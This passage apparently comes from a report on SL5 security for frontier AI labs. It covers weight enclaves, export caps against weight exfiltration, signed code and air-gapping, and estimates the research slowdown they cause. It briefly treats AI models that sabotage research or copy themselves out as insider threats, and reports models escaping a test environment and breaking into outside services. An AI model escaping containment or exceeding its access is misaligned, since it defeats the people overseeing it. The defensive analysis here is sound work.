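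The cap would be more than enough for ordinary results, such as loss curves and error logs. If 500 researchers shared 10.8 GB per day, each could export about 22 MB. But the cap would be much too low for some studies of a model's internal workings. In a model with 100 layers and 10,000 values per layer, recording every layer's output at two bytes per value produces 2 MB for each token, or piece of text, that the model reads. The whole laboratory could export the records for only 5,400 tokens per day, or about eight pages of text. Researchers would have to analyze such data inside the Weight Enclave, using signed code.

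The draft suggests several ways to stay under the limit. A program in the Weight Enclave can summarize results before sending them, or remove the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. A covered model could also send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, which a less capable model on the SL5 Network would carry out. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends that every outgoing message from a server that runs models must match an incoming request, so that a malicious program can't start sending data on its own.

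The cap does almost nothing to protect ideas. The researcher's fifty lines of code might take up 2 kilobytes, which would cross a 1-megabit link in about 0.02 seconds. The outer boundary and rules about who may work inside it have to protect ideas instead.

The company will sometimes also need to move weights from one Weight Enclave to another. The draft forbids a direct network connection between them, so any transfer too large for the cap has to go on encrypted physical media. One drive could hold all 2 TB, and a thief who got both the drive and its key wouldn't have to wait 185 days. The draft's requirement that two people authorize sensitive operations on weights is therefore important.

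### Questions the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues name three main uncertainties, including whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help and whether anyone can reliably detect data designed to attack AI models. No current detection method is good enough against sophisticated attackers, so staging might delay a well-made attack without stopping it.

The third question is whether encryption can protect long-distance links from nation-states. If it can't, a company might have to train each model at a single site or carry data between sites by hand. The draft gives one speculative example, in which sites train separately and exchange their updates on physical media once a day.

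Suitable hardware may not be ready in time either. According to the draft, the memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell processors depends partly on the host computer's main processor, while SL5 requires the AI processor to control it. The draft also leaves open whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building. It treats AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the network as an insider threat, but this version has no measures specific to them.

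Government guidance for AI data centers is also at an early stage. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a legal alert, reports that NIST has released an initial public draft with basic security recommendations.

### What laboratories isolate today

AI companies already use some of these measures. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* described more than 100 security controls, including limits on the data that can leave the systems holding its model weights. Two people have to authorize access to the weights, and staff computers can run only approved programs. These controls resemble the inner boundary in the SL5 draft, but Anthropic designed them mainly to stop non-state attackers and called the limits on outgoing data preliminary.

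OpenAI has restricted access to research as well as weights, according to accounts of a July 2025 Financial Times report. Under a practice called tenting, employees can discuss a sensitive project only with colleagues who have access to it. The accounts differ on how much of the company is isolated. Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, writes that the company's computers are cut off from the wider internet. SiliconANGLE (2025) says only parts of the infrastructure are air-gapped, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* says internal systems stay offline unless approved to connect. The narrower descriptions are more believable, since a system that can connect with approval isn't air-gapped.

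Thiergart informally estimated in May 2025 that most leading laboratories were between levels 2 and 3 on RAND's scale for protecting weights, and that some researchers still kept weights on their laptops. The laboratories have probably improved since then. But after OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment in July 2026 and broke into outside services, security experts said that the most capable models may need completely air-gapped test environments (Alspach, 2026, *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*).

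### Preparing before the isolation is necessary

The SL5 Task Force wants laboratories to be able to adopt SL5 within six months of deciding to. That is possible only if they start the slow parts early. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend beginning with secure buildings, staff vetting and checks on suppliers. While chips are still being designed, companies also need to tell chipmakers which security features they want.

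Other preparations are cheap and barely affect researchers. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, an online post for chief information security officers, proposes laying extra network cables now and leaving them unused. It also suggests recording, with employees' consent, which websites they use and finding a substitute for each one. For example, the company could download Wikipedia and give some employees a separate computer for social media.

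The post also recommends testing secure ways to work with weights before making them mandatory. A company could ask engineers to try a system that requires a reviewed request each time they use the weights. If the system is too slow, they can go back to the old method while the security team improves the new one. In an emergency, engineers would have to use whatever the security team could build quickly.

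These proposals are untested, but a record of website use seems particularly worthwhile because it would show how much a team depends on the internet. The data-loader researcher might use a dozen documentation sites, which the company could copy in advance. She might also rely on an online coding assistant, which the company would have to replace with a model running inside the isolated network.

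## Estimating how fast a machine-learning team could iterate

Once the data loader works, the researcher can leave it alone. Research on the model takes many more attempts. She might test whether a different mix of training data lowers the loss, and the result determines what she tests next. The delay from a boundary depends on how long each crossing takes and how many of these attempts have to cross it.

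### Six steps and where they cross a boundary

In each research cycle, a researcher has an idea, changes the code, tests the change on a small scale, runs the full experiment, reads the results and decides what to try next. The table compares three layouts. In the first, she writes code on the low side and runs it on the high side. In the second, she does all her research on the high side and occasionally imports something from outside. The third is the isolated network in the SL5 draft, with a signed-code inner zone.

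| Step | Code low, runs high | All research high | Signed-code inner zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | No crossing | Import if it needs a new outside dataset | Import if it needs a new outside dataset |
| Code change | No crossing | Import if it needs a new library | Import if it needs a new library |
| Small test | No crossing, but the test uses stand-in data | No crossing | No crossing, since unsigned code can run in a confined environment |
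| Full run | Code goes up after review | No crossing | Code goes in after testing and signing, if the run uses protected weights |
| Reading of results | Results come down after review | No crossing | Results come out over a link with a speed limit |
| Next decision | No crossing | No crossing | No crossing |

With code on the low side, every cycle includes two reviews. In the other layouts, many cycles need none.

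### A 30-day example

Suppose the researcher needs four hours to change the code and test it, and the full run takes 20 hours. If she reads the results and chooses the next experiment immediately, she completes one cycle a day, or 30 in 30 days.

| Arrangement | Hours per cycle | Cycles in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| No boundary | 4 + 20 = 24 | 30 |
| Code low, runs high, with a day's review in each direction | 4 + 24 + 20 + 24 = 72 | 10 |
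| The same, but she reads results on the high side | 4 + 24 + 20 = 48 | 15 |
| She also edits on the high side, and one cycle in five needs a day's import | 4 + 20 + (24 ÷ 5) = 28.8 | 25 |

Reading results on the high side saves more time per cycle than editing code there. Editing there as a second step still adds more cycles, because reading results there has already shortened the cycle.

The same arithmetic applies to the signed-code inner zone. If one run in five uses protected weights and needs a day for testing and signing, she completes 25 cycles. A colleague who studies how the protected model works internally might need new signed code for every run, and would then complete only 15.

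A one-day review is optimistic. In the earlier example, the package took ten days to get from finished change to running program. With that delay on the way up and one day on the way down, a cycle would take 12 days, and she would complete two or three in a month. The example also assumes that reviewers work at weekends.

The length of the run matters too. Two days of review slow short experiments far more than long ones:

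| Coding and run | Without review | With two days of review | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour of coding, 1-hour run | 2 hours | 50 hours | 25 times |
| 4 hours of coding, 20-hour run | 24 hours | 72 hours | 3 times |
| 4 hours of coding, 10-day run | 244 hours | 292 hours | 1.2 times |

### Why parallel runs are only a partial remedy

With a day's review in each direction, the training processors are in use for only 20 of every 72 hours. The researcher could keep them busy with three separate lines of research, starting a run in a different line each day. She would again complete 30 experiments a month, without more processors. But each line would still advance by only ten experiments a month, because she can't choose the next one until that line's previous result comes down.

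This matters because teams often develop models one change at a time. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops open models, trained a language model. It recommends testing each change against the current version, keeping it if it helps, and testing the next change against the result. The parts of a model interact, so two changes that each help may not help together.

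The researcher can recover some of the lost decisions by planning ahead. If an experiment has a yes-or-no result, she can send it up with both possible follow-ups and ignore the one that turns out to be irrelevant. She then makes two successive decisions per round using three runs, or 20 decisions in ten rounds. To get back to 30, she would need to make three decisions per round, which takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 runs each time, or 70 in all.

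That works for a search with predictable steps, such as splitting a dataset to find a faulty record, but not when the result is a surprise. She couldn't have written the fix for empty records before she knew there were any.

### How long real experiments take

Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 11 trillion tokens. Training took 24 days, according to *Bluesky Thread* (2025), a post about the model's design. Two days of review would have added about 8% to that. Larger models take longer. Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters, took 54 days on 16,384 GPUs.

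Experiments and debugging took more than 160,000 additional GPU-hours, over half as many as the final run, according to *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, a summary of the playbook. The settings in the post imply that the final run used 384 GPUs, which together would have needed about 17 days for that much experimenting and debugging. Hugging Face wants experiments to run as fast as possible so that a team can test more ideas, and a slow review would harm these experiments most.

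Hugging Face says that speed of iteration consistently distinguishes successful training teams, but this is a judgment from experience rather than a measurement. Its example compares teams that train a model every quarter with teams that train one every year, and a few days of review matter less on that scale.

### Changing the code during a run

Researchers also change the training program while a long run is under way. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 9,582 restarts to change code or data on the Chinese technology company's platform over three months, or 17.3% of all recorded incidents. The platform handled 778,135 training jobs in that time, so most jobs had no such restart. But long jobs can be interrupted many times. One on about 1,000 GPUs went through 28 runs in ten days, or about one every nine hours. Some of these interruptions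 were due to infrastructure faults, and others to engineers changing the training method.

If every change had needed a day's review, the engineers could not have tried one, seen its effect and tried another on the same day. But many changes can wait, and ByteDance's system holds them until a failure stops the job anyway. Failures are frequent at this scale. Wan and colleagues cite a report from Meta of a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours on 16,000 GPUs. A laboratory with a signed-code zone could get changes signed while the old version keeps training, then install them at the next failure. ByteDance's system can also go back to earlier code to check whether a new change caused a fault, and in a signed-code zone that earlier code would already be signed.

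Waiting wastes much more compute when the job has stopped. Wan and colleagues traced 92 incidents from a month of jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs. Users' code caused 47, and hardware or other infrastructure caused 45. Both kinds produced the same symptoms, such as a job that hangs without an error message, so engineers may need detailed logs to tell them apart. One hang took more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand. If those engineers had worked on the low side and waited a day for the log, leaving 2,000 GPUs idle would have wasted 48,000 GPU-hours, nearly a third of what SmolLM3's team used for all its experiments and debugging.

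### Failures that small tests miss

*Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) describes a data-loader problem in SmolLM3's training. Training kept slowing down, even after the team moved the data to faster local drives. The loader was building an index that grew with the number of training steps, and the team solved the problem by switching to another loader. A short test could easily have missed this, because the index would still have been small.

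A second bug took longer to find. The team had split each layer's calculations among several GPUs, which should have started from different random numbers but all used the same ones. The team discovered that the model was performing worse than expected only after training it on a trillion tokens, which would take about two days at the final run's average speed. They then restarted training from the beginning.

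Better stand-in data would not have revealed either fault. To find such faults, a low-side team would need long runs on the high side, with training speeds and evaluation scores regularly released to the low side. Wan and colleagues also found that methods for dividing work among GPUs often perform worse at full scale than small tests suggest. So a team has to allow for some debugging on the full system, wherever it writes the code.

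### Updating mine detection on undersea vehicles

The US Navy's Project AMMO updates the models that unmanned underwater vehicles use to recognize mines. These models can become unreliable as conditions and threats change. The Navy ran the project with the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which helps the military adopt commercial technology. Taylor (2024), in *DoD using AI, machine learning to speed up improvements to uncrewed vehicles*, reports DIU director Doug Beck's account of the old process for one vehicle, in which operators took the software out and mailed it to engineers, who sent it back six months later.

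Domino's *Mean time to effect* (2026) says that AMMO cut retraining from 12 months to six days, and installation on the vehicles from six months to six days. Domino has an interest in these figures because it supplies the platform and has won a follow-on contract worth up to $99.7 million. The Navy and the DIU partly agree with them. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* gives a 97% reduction from six months at an exercise in fall 2023, which would leave about five and a half days. But *U.S. Navy improves underwater mine detection with Domino Data Lab*, a summary of a vendor case study, gives two weeks for each step.

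The improvement came mostly from changes other than faster review at a boundary. The Navy had updated software only when it maintained the vehicles, and AMMO separated the two schedules. AMMO also put three contractor teams in one IL5 environment, where each could reach only its own data. IL5 is unclassified, so these figures can't be used to estimate how long it would take to move a model onto a Secret network. They suggest that a team should look for delays outside the security process before attributing them to the boundary.

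### Retraining Project Maven in the field

Project Maven, the Pentagon program that uses AI to find objects in drone video, began with a low-side prototype. According to Lawfare, a startup received $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage, and the demonstration helped persuade the deputy defense secretary to approve the program in April 2017. Allen (2017) reports that analysts began using the first algorithms in early December. By then, people had labeled more than 150,000 images, and the team had built its own GPU clusters because the department's computers were unsuitable. Users tested early versions before the dataset and computers were complete, so developers found mistakes quickly.

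After the first deployment in Africa, the team retrained the model six times in five days, or once every 20 hours. C4ISRNET reported how Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, the project's deputy chief, described the process at a Washington conference in May 2018:

1. An analyst notices a mistake, such as a palm tree that the model has labeled as a person, and presses a button marked "Train AI".
2. The software saves the video frames before and after the mistake.
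3. Staff take the frames out of the combat region and correct the labels.
4. A developer retrains the model and sends it back to the field.

Floyd said that all this took about a day or less. He said one reason for early mistakes was that a model might learn from video of one region and then analyze another. Tests on the original video would not have caught these mistakes. His solution, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s Big AI Program, Maven, Already Hunts Data in Middle East, Africa* (2018), was to deploy a model at about 80% of the desired capability and expect to retrain it from the first day.

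Maven's pace is close to the daily cycle in the 30-day example, but its boundary may have been easier to cross. Some data labelers were still waiting for clearances, so at least part of the material apparently didn't require a clearance. The saved frames also had a predictable format, which makes them easier to handle than an unexpected error log. Floyd didn't say how much of the day went to security review.

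### Building a nuclear safeguard from both sides

Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, is a better example of development across a classification boundary. Together they built a classifier, a model that sorts conversations into those that may concern nuclear weapons development and harmless ones. The NNSA could not share all its nuclear knowledge, and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations. They divided the work as follows:

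1. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment.
2. The agency wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that it could share with the company.
3. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier, then tested it on synthetic conversations instead of real ones.
4. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labeled these correctly, and Anthropic made changes and repeated the test.

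The slow release happened early. Anthropic could then develop the classifier on its own systems, and only test conversations, labels and comments had to move between the two organizations in each round. Neither has published how many rounds there were or how long each took, so the only useful timing is the year of testing.

In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning conversations and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that only about 27% of the test conversations were harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300, so if they were all used in this test, roughly 80 were harmless. With a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be almost 4%.

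Once the classifier handled real traffic, it flagged some harmless discussions of events in the Middle East, which a second system then cleared by reviewing related conversations together. Real users' questions were more ambiguous than the synthetic examples, which had been clear cases. A low-side team that relies on stand-in data should expect the same difficulty and leave time for another round after the first real test.

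### Plans to train commercial models on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported, citing a US defense official, that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* and Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* repeat that account, so they don't independently confirm it. Engadget named OpenAI and xAI as likely participants.

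Training would take place in an accredited data center, using a copy of the company's model. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company employees would see it only rarely and with a clearance. The engineers who know the training code best would therefore usually be unable to examine the records that make it fail, and would need cleared colleagues or carefully written error reports. The Pentagon planned to start with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, which should expose some bugs before the work moves to classified data, where they are harder to discuss.

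The plan also drew security objections. Intelligence agencies limit each analyst to the secrets that the job requires. Former CIA analyst Brian Raymond told German that a model trained on everything could reveal a secret to anyone who asked the right question. Raymond's company sells an alternative called retrieval, in which software looks up documents that the user is allowed to see and gives them to the model with the question. The model doesn't keep the documents afterward.

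Retrieval also makes updates faster, because staff can add a new report to the library without a training run. It may work less well if the model needs to learn a new skill, such as interpreting data from an unfamiliar sensor. A team could begin with retrieval and train only if the model still performs badly when given the right documents.

### The case that isolation costs little

People who think an AI company could work in isolation without slowing down much usually assume it would move whole research teams inside. The researchers would then have the data, computers and error logs in one place, and most iterations would require no transfers between networks. The core group could also be small. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people with enough computing power could now pretrain a model like Llama 3, although later training and other specialties require more people.

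A few programmers have described working offline in online discussions, but their accounts include no measurements. One developer who spent about six years on an air-gapped network found it annoying but workable. He expected that an AI company could build a much more comfortable offline environment if it started early. For example, a company with time to experiment could open a second secure office near employees who wanted a shorter commute, whereas in an emergency it would probably forbid them to work from home.

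Another programmer with experience of offline work thought that software engineering would probably be manageable with a capable coding model on the isolated network. The biggest remaining problem was documentation, which many projects make difficult to download and which can be hard to search offline. The programmer had also struggled to find a half-remembered historical figure in an offline encyclopedia until a small language model supplied the name. Some software also failed without an internet connection.

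Neither person was describing training large models, which needs more specialized software and hardware. But a laboratory has an advantage over most isolated organizations because it can run its own coding models inside the isolated network.

### The case that imports, debugging and review dominate

The optimistic estimate of 25 cycles a month depends on imports being rare and quick. If the researcher waits for each import instead of working on something else, the number falls as follows:

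| Share of cycles that need an import | Import takes 1 day | Import takes 5 days | Import takes 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 29 | 24 | 20 |
| 1 in 5 | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| 1 in 2 | 20 | 9 | 5 |

If she needs one import every five cycles and waits ten days for each, she is back to ten cycles a month, the same as when she wrote code on the low side and reviews took one day.

Losing outside AI tools could slow the work further. A skeptic in one online discussion pointed out that a company might need a separate agreement with each supplier to install its product on the isolated network. The official who told Vincent that four hours of work on government systems took 20 minutes at home also complained of being unable to build agents on those systems. If the researcher's coding time fell from four hours to 20 minutes, she would complete 35 cycles a month instead of 30, since the 20-hour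 run takes up most of the day. With a one-hour run, the same saving would make each cycle almost four times as fast. A ban on outside tools would therefore slow work most when it consists of many short experiments, unless the tools inside were equally good.

Replacing a tool can also take months. In March 2026, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving military operations off Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The move was still unfinished in September. The Pentagon was changing suppliers across a large department, so a single research team could probably switch faster.

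Any remaining delay matters more when research is automated. If an AI model needs five minutes to write an experiment and an hour to run it, adding one day of review makes each cycle about 23 times as long. This is a good reason for the SL5 draft to let AI-run experiments take place outside the Weight Enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues list the need to keep innovating quickly among the considerations behind their work, but the draft includes no estimate of how much its rules would slow researchers.

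Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish proposed that outside auditors examine AI models in secure rooms, and that researchers use locked-down laptops. They asked whether working in such a room would reduce an auditor's productivity by 20%, a factor of two or a factor of ten, and left the question for later work. In the 30-day example, different delays lead to reductions of roughly these three sizes. Occasional one-day imports reduce the number of cycles by about 17%, a one-day delay in every cycle halves it, and a nine-day delay in every cycle cuts it to a tenth.

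The optimistic case is more convincing for a team that works entirely inside and has good coding tools there. A team that must send every experiment across a boundary will probably be several times slower unless its runs last for weeks. A laboratory could find out which description fits by asking its researchers to record for a month which experiments need a new package, dataset or outside service. If one in twenty does, even ten-day imports would leave 20 cycles a month. If half do, the laboratory should build up its internal supply of software and data before cutting the connection.
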